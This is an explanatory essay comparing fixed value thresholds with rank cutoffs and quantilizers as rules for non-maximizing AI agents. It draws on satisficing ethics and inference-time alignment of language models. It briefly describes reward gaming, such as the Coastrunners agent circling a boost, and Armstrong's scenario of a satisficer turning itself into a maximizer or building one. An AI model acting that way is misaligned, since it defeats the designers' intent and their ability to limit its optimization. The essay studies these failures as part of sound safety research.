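# Rank cutoffs and fixed value thresholds as definitions of an acceptable AI action

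## Two ways to define a good-enough action

The textbook model of an artificial agent is a maximizer, which scores its available actions and takes the one with the highest score. A non-maximizing agent needs a rule for which actions are good enough. Accepting a good-enough action instead of seeking the best one is called satisficing, an idea that goes back to the economist Herbert Simon in the 1950s. Researchers in AI safety have proposed two main rules. A fixed value threshold accepts every action whose estimated value reaches a set level. A rank cutoff accepts every action that places in, for example, the top 1% of a reference distribution of ordinary actions. The two rules are easy to confuse because they can accept exactly the same actions as long as the value estimates and the reference distribution stay the same.

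Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to choose its purchasing plan for the next quarter. A plan settles which suppliers to use, how much of each item to order and when the deliveries arrive. The agent gives each plan a score based on price, delivery times and how many days the stock would last. Four terms describe the situation:

- The option set, A, contains every plan the agent could submit, including plans that no human buyer would think of.
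- The value estimate, U(a), is the score of plan a.
- The true value, V(a), is how good plan a would be by the standard the hospital cares about. The agent cannot read it directly, so the score stands in for it.
- The reference distribution, P, is a probability distribution over plans. Here it describes what the hospital's own purchasing staff would draw up, with each plan weighted by how likely they are to propose it.

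We want a non-maximizing rule only because U and V differ. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, treats true value as the sum of an explicit reward, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit reward, which the designer left out. In one of Carey's examples, an agent trained on the boat-racing game Coastrunners maximized its score by circling over a single boost and never finished the race. In the hospital, the implicit reward might be resilience. A plan that places every order with one very cheap distributor could get a very high score but leave the wards without syringes when that distributor's warehouse floods.

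Such failures tend to occur at the top of the score range. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses this as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that tracks a goal well under ordinary conditions tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes the measure hard. A higher score probably means a better plan among those that staff would normally write, but among the most extreme plans in the option set, it may mean only that the plan exploits something the score omits.

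The reference distribution defines which actions count as ordinary. Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) describes it as the domain where the value estimate is well-behaved, and gives human choices as an example. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes it as a set of outputs that people consider normal, or unlikely to lead to doom. The usual output of an earlier AI model could also serve as the reference distribution, if people trusted that model.

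### The two rules

In symbols, with b standing for a plan drawn at random from P:

- Fixed value threshold: plan a is acceptable when U(a) ≥ t.
- Rank cutoff: plan a is acceptable when Pr[U(b) ≥ U(a)] ≤ q.

Under the second line, plan a is acceptable if at most a fraction q of the reference distribution scores at least as high as it does. With q = 0.01, the plan has to be in the top 1% of what staff would produce. The agent needs only the plan's own score to apply the first rule, but it also needs the distribution of reference plans' scores to apply the second. Neither rule requires it to find the best plan available, unlike percentage-of-best rules, which accept a plan worth at least, say, 90% of the best one.

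Fixed thresholds resemble Thomas Hurka's absolute-level satisficing in philosophy, and they appear in current engineering too. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) applies one to language models that reason step by step before they answer. Its method requires the safety score of the reasoning so far to be at least τ but does not try to raise it further, because maximizing safety could make answers overcautious and reasoning worse. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, generalize the idea to several measures. Their agent aims for expected totals inside an "aspiration set", a region of acceptable values. For example, an instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit for no more than one euro each defines such a region by setting an exact quantity and a price limit, with nothing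 to maximize. A single threshold is the simplest relative of this approach, with one measure and one minimum.

The best-known use of a rank cutoff is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor introduced at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A quantilizer draws its action at random from the top fraction q of the reference distribution, in proportion to the reference probabilities. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, calls this a formalization of satisficing, which it defines as reaching a minimal threshold of expected utility. One of the standard introductions to rank cutoffs therefore presents them as a version of the threshold idea, and that description is fair at any one moment.

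### Converting a rank into a threshold

The acceptance rate S(t) of a threshold t is the probability that a plan drawn from the reference distribution scores at least t. It falls as t rises, from 1 at the bottom of the score range towards 0 at the top. If the distribution of scores is continuous, for every q there is a threshold t at which S(t) = q, and "in the top q" means the same as "scores at least t".

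Suppose the scores of the hospital's reference plans follow a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 10. The top 1% then begins 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, at about 73.3. An agent that accepts the top 1% accepts the same plans as an agent that accepts scores of at least 73.3. This holds for every plan in the option set, including plans that staff would never write. For example, a bizarre plan with a score of 80 and a reference probability of zero passes both tests.

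| Rank cutoff q | Equivalent threshold t | Average score of an accepted reference plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62.8 | 67.5 |
| 1% | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| 0.1% | 80.9 | 83.7 |

Carey's formal definition of a quantilizer converts the rank cutoff q into a score threshold, which is the smallest score that a reference action exceeds with probability at most q.

Ties can prevent a threshold from matching a rank cutoff exactly. Suppose that 0.6% of the reference distribution scores above 75 and that a single plan, with a reference probability of 1%, scores exactly 75. No threshold yields an acceptance rate of exactly 1%, because "at least 75" accepts 1.6% and anything stricter accepts 0.6% or less. Carey's definition handles this by counting only part of the boundary plan's probability, so the plans above 75 get 60% of the quantilizer's probability and the plan at 75 gets the remaining 40%. The issue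 hardly matters with thousands of plans and finely graded scores, but it would come up constantly in a system that scores actions from 1 to 5.

### Accepting a plan and picking one

Both rules classify plans as acceptable or unacceptable, but neither determines which acceptable plan the agent submits. Much of the disagreement about satisficing agents is about that choice.

One option is to take the first acceptable plan found. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) gives this as the standard definition of satisficing, in which the agent explores until some action exceeds the aspiration level, then sticks with that action. The appeal is that the agent does less searching. However, the plan it chooses depends on the order of the search. An agent that starts from last year's plan and makes small changes will probably choose a plan close to last year's. One that starts with the most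 aggressive discounts will choose a different plan, even though both plans meet the same threshold.

Another option is to take the highest-scoring acceptable plan, but if any plan passes, this is the plan a maximizer would have chosen, so the acceptability test is irrelevant. *Mild optimization*, an encyclopedia-style entry on agents that do not try too hard, illustrates this with an AI that must paint one car pink and accepts any policy with at least a 0.95 chance of success. The rule permits a modest policy, but it also permits one with a 0.99999999 chance, however extreme the measures involved. A policy in which the AI replaces itself with a maximizer would probably pass too.

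The entry raises this as a problem for satisficing, then presents quantilizers as a possible improvement. But a rank cutoff alone has the same problem. "In the top 1%" and "at least 73.3" cover the same plans here, so both include the extreme ones. The quantilizer differs in how it picks from those plans.

A quantilizer draws from the accepted plans in proportion to the reference distribution, so if staff would propose one accepted plan ten times as often as another, it is ten times as likely to be chosen. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) instead models satisficing by giving every accepted plan an equal chance. In its example, three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, the threshold is 3, and the agent picks each of the two passing outcomes half the time. This difference matters more in a large option set, where an equal draw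 can put much of the probability on plans that almost nobody would propose.

If an agent samples plans from the reference distribution P until one meets its threshold, the plan it finds is a random draw from P restricted to the accepted plans. With a threshold of 73.3, which accepts the top 1% of plans, the agent behaves exactly like a quantilizer with q = 0.01, without computing ranks. This search takes 100 samples on average.

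### The risk multiplier

The case for drawing in proportion to P is that it limits how far the agent can depart from ordinary behaviour. Call the acceptance rate r. The agent draws from P but discards every plan that fails the test, so the probability of each accepted plan has to grow until the total is 1 again:

Q(a) = P(a) / r for accepted plans, and Q(a) = 0 for the rest.

Every accepted plan therefore becomes 1/r times as likely as it was under the reference distribution, and no plan's probability rises by a larger factor. This factor, called the risk multiplier, is 100 when the acceptance rate is 1%.

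The multiplier limits hidden harm. Suppose one staff plan in 10,000 contains a dangerous flaw that the score doesn't reflect. In the worst case, all the flawed plans score in the top 1%, and a random draw from the top 1% picks one with probability 1 in 100. This limit holds for any flaw, however inaccurate the score is. MIRI reports the same multipliers for expected cost, which is at most 10 times that of the reference distribution for a top-10% quantilizer and at most 100 times for a top-1% quantilizer. Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this kind of limit. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, if the average error under the trusted distribution is below c, an agent that keeps the top fraction f overestimates the value of its choice by at most c/f in expectation.

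Other ways of picking a plan don't provide this protection. Suppose the highest-scoring plan has a reference probability of one in ten million. An agent that always takes it raises its probability by a factor of ten million. An equal draw can be nearly as bad. If 1,000 plans pass the test and one of them has a reference probability of one in a billion, its chance of selection is now one in a thousand, a million times higher than before. If the reference probability is zero, there is no finite multiplier. Carey shows that a strategy that gives any weight to such an action has no guaranteed minimum performance when hidden losses are unlimited.

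Researchers usually state the ceiling for quantilizers, but the derivation above uses only the acceptance rate, so the ceiling also applies to a threshold agent that draws in proportion to P. That agent's risk multiplier is 1/S(t), which is also 100 in the hospital example at t = 73.3.

The multiplier also measures selection pressure, which is how hard the rule pushes the agent away from ordinary behaviour and towards high scores. In the table above, going from the top 10% to the top 1% raises the average score by about 9 points and the multiplier from 10 to 100. Going on to the top 0.1% adds another 7 points and raises the multiplier to 1,000. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. The score and the multiplier do rise together, but this seems too quick as a general verdict, because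 how much the score rises with each increase in the multiplier depends on the shape of the distribution.

A rank cutoff fixes the selection pressure and a fixed threshold fixes the value level, and in each case the other quantity depends on the reference plans. Suppose the staff at a second hospital write better plans, with a mean score of 60 and the same spread. A 1% rank cutoff keeps the multiplier at 100 there and raises the minimum acceptable score to 83.3. A threshold of 73.3 keeps the minimum where it was, but about 9% of reference plans now meet it, so the multiplier drops to about 11.

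Conditions change even within a single hospital. New suppliers enter the market, and the agent can assemble plans that did not exist when someone chose t or q. The score may turn out to be wrong, perhaps by a few points on every plan or badly on a few plans near the top. The reference distribution can also change. If the hospital replaces the record of its staff's plans with plans from an AI model, the top 1% of "ordinary" plans will change each time the model improves.

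## The case for a fixed value threshold

Supporters of a fixed threshold argue that the task or the people it serves determine how good a plan has to be. A hospital ward uses the same number of syringes a day after a new supplier enters the market. A purchasing plan that keeps every ward stocked and stays within budget is therefore good enough, whether the agent had ten alternatives or ten million. Once the agent finds such a plan, it has no reason to keep searching. This matters because further searching leads towards the extreme scores that deserve the least trust.

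Simon called such a standard the aspiration level. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) gives the example of a foraging animal, which needs enough energy to survive the night rather than the most it could collect.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) makes a version of this case for AI. It defines satisficing as meeting several thresholds at once without pushing any single objective to the extreme. A surplus on one threshold cannot make up for a shortfall on another. Its model is the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", a framework of social and planetary boundaries, and its suggestions for AI include limits on data centre energy and computing power. For the hospital, this would mean separate minimum standards for stock, delivery time and cost, so that a very low price could not compensate for empty shelves. These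 standards would rule out some bad plans that a single combined score would allow, but only if someone had specified the relevant standard.

### Absolute levels in ethics

Michael Slote brought satisficing into moral philosophy in the 1980s, with examples in which a person reasonably declines something better. In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, Hurka (2004) finds two claims in Slote's work. One is that an outcome is good enough if it is above some absolute level of goodness. The other, comparative satisficing, is that an outcome is good enough if it is reasonably close to the best available.

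Hurka defends the absolute version with one of Slote's examples. You have had a good lunch and are not hungry, but you would enjoy one of the free chocolate bars nearby. On a maximizing view, you act wrongly if you don't get one. Hurka finds this implausible. He also thinks a bystander who could fetch the chocolate for you has no duty to do so when you are feeling fine, though she would if you were miserable.

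The absolute version can still be demanding. If someone is so far below the threshold that nothing can raise them to it, Hurka's principle requires you to do everything you can for them, just as maximizing does. If they are already above it, the principle requires nothing.

Hurka thinks an absolute threshold works for happiness but not for achievement. A Bach or an Einstein could pass any ordinary threshold of achievement with little effort, and a threshold high enough to challenge them would be irrelevant to almost everyone else. On the absolute view, the most gifted people would then have no duty to develop their talents past the ordinary threshold, which Hurka considers clearly wrong. On happiness, he agrees in part with the philosopher Joseph Raz, who called it a "satiable" value. Hurka himself claims that a happy person could become happier, but that nobody has a moral duty to make them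 so. He presents these conclusions as a balance of intuitions and allows that either principle is logically compatible with either kind of value.

This suggests that a fixed threshold suits some AI tasks much better than others. When the task is keeping wards stocked, there is a natural point at which they have enough. Finding a treatment for a fatal disease has no such point, and any number the designers chose would look arbitrary as soon as a better treatment came within reach. In the Einstein case, Hurka dislikes that a fixed threshold lets a very capable agent stop after a small effort, but designers may want a machine to do this if high scores are unreliable.

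### When nothing reaches the threshold

Ben Bradley stated the absolute view precisely in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006), mainly to criticize it. *In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism* (Rogers, 2010) restates the rule: an act is right if and only if its utility is at least a fixed number n or it maximizes utility. The number n corresponds to the threshold t, and the second clause covers cases where no act reaches it.

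This rule accepts exactly the acts that maximize a capped value, min(U(a), t), which equals the ordinary value up to t and stays flat above it. There are two cases to check:

- At least one act reaches t. The highest possible capped value is then t. Every act with U(a) ≥ t attains it, and every other act falls short. Bradley's rule accepts the same acts, because an act with the highest utility must also have reached t.
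- No act reaches t. The cap then has no effect, so maximizing the capped value means maximizing U. Bradley's rule also accepts only the acts with the highest utility.

An agent that follows Bradley's rule is therefore a maximizer with a flat-topped value function. With a threshold of 73.3, hospital plans that score 74 and 98 tie for first place. But a threshold set too high brings back the behaviour it was supposed to prevent. If a manager sets it at 95 and the best available plan scores 91, the agent must submit that plan, even if it scores 91 only because it exploits something the score leaves out.

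The simpler rule U(a) ≥ t has no fallback clause, so it accepts nothing when no action reaches t, and the designers have to specify what the agent does then. The agent could pass the decision to a human buyer or repeat last quarter's order. Either seems safer than maximizing, although a hospital can't wait indefinitely for a buyer to order syringes.

A learning agent has a related problem. Shinriki and colleagues study an agent that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. It values each option by this formula:

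(share of past trials spent on the option) × (average reward so far − aspiration level)

If an option's average is above the aspiration level, frequent use increases its value and the agent keeps choosing it. If every option is below the level, frequent use makes an option's value more negative, so the agent moves to options it has rarely tried. If no option can reach the level, the agent never settles on one. In Shinriki and colleagues' simulations, adjusting the level in light of the evidence reduced the agent's expected loss relative to always choosing the best option. However, an aspiration level that follows the available rewards is no longer fixed, so it loses its independence from the alternatives, which was one of the main reasons for wanting a threshold.

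The equivalence also depends on whether the cap applies to each outcome or to the expected value of the whole action. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong gives the example of an agent that values paperclips and has a target of 9. A 90% chance of ten paperclips has an expected value of 9, so it meets the target. If the designers instead cap the value of each outcome at 9, and the remaining 10% chance yields no paperclips, the same action is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Raising the chance of success to 99% increases its value to 8.91, so the agent gains from any increase in certainty. Armstrong describes such an agent obsessively counting the paperclips it already has. Capping the action's expected value avoids this incentive.

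### Blocking a better outcome

Bradley's main objection is that satisficing rules permit people to prevent good outcomes for no reason. Suppose the hospital's standing orders would renew automatically and score 90. The purchasing agent cancels them and submits a new plan that scores 75 and neither saves money nor reduces risk. The new plan is acceptable under the threshold rule because 75 is above 73.3.

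The moral cases are more disturbing. Timothy Mulgan describes a runaway trolley carrying ten passengers towards a cliff. Mary can stop it by throwing a heavy sandbag onto the track, or by shooting a bystander, Bob, whose body would fall in front of it. Mulgan worries that a satisficing view would let her shoot Bob, even if throwing the sandbag required no sacrifice from her. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because any threshold below the best available outcome can still permit pointless losses.

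John Turri replied to Mulgan in 2005 that settling for a worse outcome requires a good reason. In a passage Rogers quotes, Turri says that a duty to promote a better outcome is not too demanding if it takes no appreciable personal sacrifice. Under this requirement, Mary must use the sandbag.

In his 2006 article, Bradley considered a rule that excuses people from doing the best only when doing so would require self-sacrifice. He accepted that it ruled out pointless losses but objected that it still let a person prevent a better outcome for a reason that wasn't good enough. Rogers therefore requires the sacrifice to be significant compared with what is at stake. His view also lets people pass up improvements that are not appreciable given the effort involved. In one example, Trent may stay on his bench instead of walking to a snack stand for a candy bar. Rogers admits that judgments about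 significance are largely intuitive and that he has no precise algorithm for making them.

In *Willpower Satisficing* (*Noûs*), Chappell abandons the idea of a fixed level at which outcomes are good enough. On his view, an act is permissible if it does at least as much good as every alternative that is either acceptably burdensome or no more burdensome than the act itself. He measures burdens by willpower. Deciding to donate a large part of your savings takes a lot of willpower, but leaving the same transfer in place after discovering that you set it up while sleepwalking might take much less. On this view, morality can demand effort only up to a ceiling, and within that ceiling you must do as much good as you can.

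Chappell's rule rules out needlessly cancelling the standing orders, since leaving them alone is no more burdensome and does more good. He thinks the most serious objection to his view is that it may leave too little room for personal projects. For example, someone training for a marathon could often do more good by spending the same willpower on a moral cause.

These replies seem to answer Bradley, but they don't justify a fixed threshold for machines. All three depend on how burdensome an act is for the agent, and a purchasing agent presumably has no willpower to conserve. If every plan is equally easy for it, Chappell's rule accepts only the best plan, so the agent is maximizing again. Designers could instead treat money, computing power or irreversible changes as the burden, but the agent would then do the best it could within a budget, still choosing from the top of the score range.

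A better defence in the AI case is that Bradley's objection concerns true value, whereas the agent compares estimates. Choosing a plan that scores 75 over one that scores 98 is a pointless loss only if the second plan really is better, and there may be good reason to doubt that. This defence doesn't excuse the agent that cancels the standing orders, because those orders are familiar and nobody has a special reason to distrust their score. A simple remedy in that case is for the agent to check first whether leaving things alone meets the threshold, and to intervene only if it doesn't. This is close to Hurka's principle, which requires nothing when the situation is already good enough.

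The remedy has limits. If the standing orders would score 70, the agent has to act, and it may submit a plan that scores 75 when an equally ordinary plan would have scored 85. Supporters of fixed thresholds have to accept some losses like this.

### Machines that settle for enough

The most famous argument against satisficing agents relies on the fact that a bare threshold lets an agent take any action that passes. Armstrong points out that a satisficer able to modify itself could become a maximizer, or could build a separate one to do its work. If the change takes few resources, a maximizer should achieve at least as much as the original agent, so this action passes the threshold whenever an ordinary plan does. It might also be a more reliable way of staying above the threshold in future. In the title of his post, Armstrong says that satisficers "want" to become maximizers, which goes further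 than his argument supports. An agent with only a pass/fail test has no preference between the maximizer and a modest purchasing plan. It will rarely come across the maximizer option if it searches through plans that staff might write, but it will probably find it quickly if it looks for the most secure way to meet its target.

One response is to make the goal more specific. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes algorithms that make the expected value of some variable equal to a target, rather than at least equal to it. An agent told to have a 95% chance of success would then reject a policy with a 99.999999% chance. This still allows some extreme options, however, because a 50/50 gamble between 0 and 200 has the same expected value as a certain 100.

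Researchers have also studied thresholds in multi-armed bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. *Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2017) splits satisficing into satisfaction, which means that an option's reward reaches a set level, and sufficiency, which means that the agent is confident enough of this to stop looking. The paper shows that its satisficing problems are equivalent to standard bandit problems with maximizing objectives, much as Bradley's rule is equivalent to maximizing a capped value. The choice of objective still affects whether the agent explores forever or only a finite number of times. *Correction to "Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems"* (2021) repaired the proof of one of the paper's performance bounds.

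*Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (Michel et al., 2023) measures performance by satisficing regret, which counts only shortfalls below the threshold. It proves that total satisficing regret can stay below a constant, however long the agent runs, if at least one option is good enough, correcting a contrary claim in earlier work. If no option is good enough, the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of trials, as it does for standard algorithms. One advantage of a fixed threshold is therefore that an agent with a reachable target loses only a limited total amount while learning, because it can stop experimenting.

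### Thresholds for language models

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies fixed thresholds most directly to current AI. Its method, SITAlign, steers a language model as it writes, without changing the model's weights. It uses reward models, which are separate models trained to score text for qualities such as helpfulness. Earlier methods often maximized a weighted sum of several such scores. SITAlign maximizes one score and requires the others only to reach a threshold.

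The first experiment tested whether a threshold made sense for harmlessness. The researchers took prompts from a safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, and had a small open model, Zephyr-7B-β, write 20 responses to each. A reward model scored the harmlessness of the responses from −36 to 0. The researchers divided this range into six equal bands and asked GPT-4 which responses were harmless. The proportion it judged harmless rose with the score. GPT-4 approved about 90% of the responses that scored −12 or higher, and the researchers took −12 as the threshold.

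With helpfulness as the main goal, the method solves this problem each time the model is about to produce a token (a word or part of a word):

maximize E[helpfulness] − β × KL(new model, original model), subject to E[harmlessness] ≥ t

E stands for the expected score of the finished response. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new token probabilities depart from the original ones, and β controls how heavily the method penalizes that departure. SITAlign considers ten candidate tokens and estimates their scores by sampling possible continuations of the response. It then raises the probability of tokens with a high value of helpfulness + λ × harmlessness, where λ is the weight harmlessness needs for the response to meet the threshold. In the exact solution, λ is zero when the response would clear the threshold comfortably anyway, so the method stops trading helpfulness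 for extra harmlessness. Calculating λ exactly for every token would take too long, so SITAlign approximates it.

The researchers tested three pairs of goals on models that were small for their time. GPT-4 compared each method's responses with those of a baseline model and counted wins and ties.

| Score to maximize | Score that must reach a threshold | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Zephyr-7B-β |
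| Helpfulness | Humour | MPT-7B-Chat |
| Summary quality | Faithfulness to the source | Minotaur-7B |

In the first test, SITAlign's win-or-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% better than that of MOD, a leading method that maximizes a weighted combination of scores. In the humour test, the improvement was about 10%. MOD did better, as one would expect, on the scores that SITAlign only held to a threshold, but worse on the main score in all three tests. When the researchers raised the threshold, harmlessness improved slightly at first and then changed little, while helpfulness declined. This is decent evidence that maximizing every score can waste effort on improvements that barely affect the judge's verdicts.

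The evidence has weaknesses. GPT-4 helped choose the threshold and also judged the results, so a systematic blind spot in its judgments could go unnoticed at both stages. GPT-4 still judged about one in ten responses above the threshold to be harmful. The thresholds for the main comparison also depend on another model's output, although they stay fixed once chosen. The researchers set them at the level where responses won or tied against that model's baseline responses half the time on the secondary goal, which was −12 for harmlessness and −0.5 for humour.

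Another problem is that the constraint applies to an average. If 90% of possible continuations score −10 for harmlessness and 10% score −30, the average is exactly −12, so the method would accept this mixture even though one continuation in ten scores far below the threshold.

Finally, SITAlign satisfices on harmlessness but still maximizes helpfulness, its primary score, limited only by the penalty for departing from the original model. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether satisficing would reduce over-optimization of rewards, the language-model version of Goodhart's law. Since over-optimization is the main reason to want a non-maximizing agent, the experiments support thresholds much more as a way to balance competing goals than as a safety measure.

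*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) improves on parts of this design. It replaces the average with a probability, requiring that a sufficiently large share of the model's possible next reasoning steps reach the safety threshold, so a few excellent steps can't make up for many bad ones. Its method inserts a short phrase telling the model to think safely, but only when a step falls short. On one set of attacks designed to elicit harmful answers, the success rate against LlamaV-o1 fell from 63.33% to 5.74%, while accuracy on a mathematics benchmark barely changed, from 65.20% to 65.00%.

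A fixed threshold can be hard to reach in practice. The same experiments also tested best-of-n, which draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Under attack, even 20 candidates failed to produce a step that reached the threshold, because the acceptance rate under the model's ordinary behaviour was close to zero. With the corrective phrase, two candidates were enough. A system may therefore be able to meet a fixed threshold only by moving away from its usual distribution, and the threshold does not limit how far it moves. The corrective-phrase method tries to limit the change separately, by favouring phrases that alter the model's behaviour as little as possible.

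*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents LARA, a method that maximizes helpfulness while keeping the expected cost, a measure of harm, below a limit. LARA scores responses by reward − λ × cost. It finds a single value of λ in advance from a small set of prompts instead of estimating λ again for every token. The expected cost never rises as λ increases, so a binary search can find the right value. If the model already stays within the limit when it maximizes helpfulness alone, λ is zero and LARA scores responses by reward alone.

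Chittepu and colleagues show that when the method chooses among complete responses, λ can be interpreted exactly as the solution to the problem with a limit on expected cost. When the method steers token by token, as SITAlign does, they describe the result as a heuristic. Best-of-n with the LARA score gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the inference-time methods they tested. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) studies a related approach that puts the thresholds into training, so that models learn to optimize some objectives while holding others above set levels.

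LARA's guarantee covers the average over a population of prompts, so individual responses may exceed the limit. If users ask different kinds of questions from those in the calibration set, the chosen λ may also be wrong, and the system may no longer meet the limit, even though the limit itself stays where the designers set it.

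## The case for a rank cutoff

An agent that has to reach a fixed threshold may move far from ordinary behaviour to do so. A rank cutoff, combined with a random draw from the reference distribution, limits that movement directly. The designers choose how many times more likely any action may become than it was under the reference distribution, then accept whatever score this allows. The approach makes most sense when they trust the people or the model behind the reference distribution more than they trust the score.

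### How a quantilizer chooses

Taylor's quantilizer needs a reference distribution P, a value estimate U and a fraction q. It then works as follows:

1. Rank the actions in P from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Go down the ranking, adding up the reference probabilities, until the total reaches q.
3. Discard everything below that point. If the last action would take the total past q, count only the part of its probability that fits.
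4. Divide the remaining probabilities by q, so that they add up to 1, and draw one action at random.

Suppose the hospital's staff write only five different plans. Plan A, which places every order with one very cheap distributor, has the highest score, but the staff write it only once in every hundred plans. The table gives the probability of each plan for four values of q.

| Plan | Score | q = 1 (same as staff) | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
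|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1% | 2% | 10% | 100% |
| B | 80 | 9% | 18% | 90% | 0% |
| C | 70 | 40% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| D | 60 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| E | 50 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average score | | 64.1 | 72.2 | 81 | 90 |

With q = 1 the quantilizer discards nothing, so it imitates the staff. As q falls, it becomes more likely to choose the highest-scoring plan, and at q = 0.01 or below it always chooses plan A. A quantilizer with q close to 0 is therefore a maximizer, but only over plans that staff might write. If the option set also contains a plan that scores 99 and has a reference probability of zero, a quantilizer will never choose it, although an ordinary maximizer would.

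### Why the cost bound holds

Let c(a) be the amount of harm from action a that the score leaves out. The designers don't know c and assume only that it is never negative.

A quantilizer's risk multiplier is 1/q, so its probability Q(a) is at most P(a)/q for every action. This includes an action on the boundary, since the quantilizer counts at most all of its reference probability before dividing by q. Multiplying each side by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives the bound on cost:

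expected cost under Q = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ P(a)c(a)/q = (expected cost under P)/q

Suppose plan A has an expected hidden cost of $1 million, from the risk of a flood at the distributor's warehouse, and the other plans have none. The staff's average hidden cost is then $10,000 per plan. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses plan A ten times as often as the staff do, so its expected hidden cost is $100,000. This is the most the bound allows, so nobody could prove a tighter bound without knowing more about the costs.

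This proof doesn't depend on U, so the designers know the bound before anyone scores a plan. They can't calculate a threshold agent's multiplier without knowing how the reference plans score.

The assumption that costs are never negative matters because it stops hidden benefits from cancelling hidden harms. Suppose half of the staff's plans carry a hidden benefit of $1 million and the other half a hidden cost of $1 million. On average the staff break even. If the harmful half happens to score higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses only from that half and loses $1 million every time. Without subtracting the benefits, the reference cost is $500,000, so the quantilizer has doubled it, which the bound allows. A decent average result is therefore not enough to make a reference distribution safe. MIRI notes in its summary that Taylor showed quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to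 be either very good or very bad. Carey examines how the guarantee changes when hidden rewards can be positive.

### Why no other rule scores higher under the same bound

Imitating the staff would also satisfy the bound, so the bound alone is a weak argument for quantilizers. Taylor's stronger result is that the quantilizer has the highest expected score of all rules that satisfy the bound for every possible cost function.

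Suppose a rule makes some action a* more than 1/q times as likely as it is under P. If the cost function equals 1 for a* and 0 for every other action, the expected cost is P(a*) under P and more than P(a*)/q under the rule, which breaks the bound. A rule that keeps the bound for every cost function must therefore give each action a probability of at most P(a)/q.

Each action can receive a probability of at most P(a)/q, and the probabilities must sum to 1. A rule gets the highest average score by raising the highest-scoring action to its limit, then the next, and so on until the total reaches 1. If a rule gives probability to a lower-scoring action while a higher-scoring one is below its limit, moving some of that probability to the higher-scoring one raises the average score. The total reaches 1 exactly when the actions at their limits have a combined reference probability of q, and the result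 is the quantilizer.

In the five-plan example with q = 0.1, the bound allows plan A a probability of up to 10% and plan B up to 90%, which together make 100%. A more cautious rule might give 5% to A, 90% to B and 5% to C. This halves the chance of plan A and lowers the average from 81 points to 80. The hospital may well prefer that trade, but it would then be choosing a stricter rule than the bound requires.

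The theorem also assumes that, as far as the designers know, the hidden harm could be in any plan. If they knew that it all came from plans with a single supplier, they could forbid those plans and maximize over the rest. MIRI also mentions an intermediate option from Taylor's paper, "targeted-impact" quantilization, which aims for low impact within a restricted domain rather than overall.

### What the designers don't need to know

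A fixed threshold is useful only if its number means something. The SITAlign researchers, for example, needed GPT-4's verdicts to find a reasonable minimum for harmlessness. A quantilizer doesn't need this step. If we double every score, or apply any other function that preserves the order, the top 1% still contains the same actions. The proof of optimality also still holds, since we fill the containers in the same order.

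This is an advantage for language models because developers often train reward models on comparisons. A person picks the better of two responses, and the model learns scores that reproduce these choices. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question whether a true numerical reward exists in such cases, beyond the order that the comparisons imply. They therefore measure a method by its win rate, which is how often its response beats one from a comparison model. If they are right, "at least 73.3" may have no stable meaning for such a score, while "better than 99% of ordinary responses" still has one.

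The designers also don't need a list of possible harms. Demski and Garrabrant compare the reference distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random apple is very likely to be fine, even though we can't be sure about any particular one. MIRI gives the example of an AI told to reduce cancer rates, which it could do by increasing the rate of some other fatal illness. If that plan is very rare in the reference distribution, it stays rare under the quantilizer, even if nobody thought of it in advance and forbade it.

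The same reasoning partly addresses Armstrong's worry that a satisficer might build a maximizer to do its work. MIRI argues that a quantilizer would avoid this if such delegation is very unusual in the reference distribution. If one staff plan in a million hands purchasing to an unrestricted optimizer, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in 10,000 choices, however well the optimizer would score. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep using quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents. Its safety here therefore depends entirely on delegation being rare. If the hospital's staff already hand most of their orders to optimizing software, the bound gives almost no protection.

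To choose q, the designers still need a rough estimate of the average harm. If staff plans cause $500 of hidden harm per quarter on average and the hospital can tolerate $20,000, then q must be at least 500/20,000, or 2.5%. But the $500 is hard to estimate. A disaster that costs $1 billion and occurs in one plan in a million adds $1,000 to the average, more than all the harm in the hospital's records contributes, and it would probably not appear in those records. Demski and Garrabrant also raise this difficulty. They describe q as a knob that seems to improve performance as the designers turn it, while the risk increases until the system fails, possibly without warning. They also ask where trusted distributions come from.

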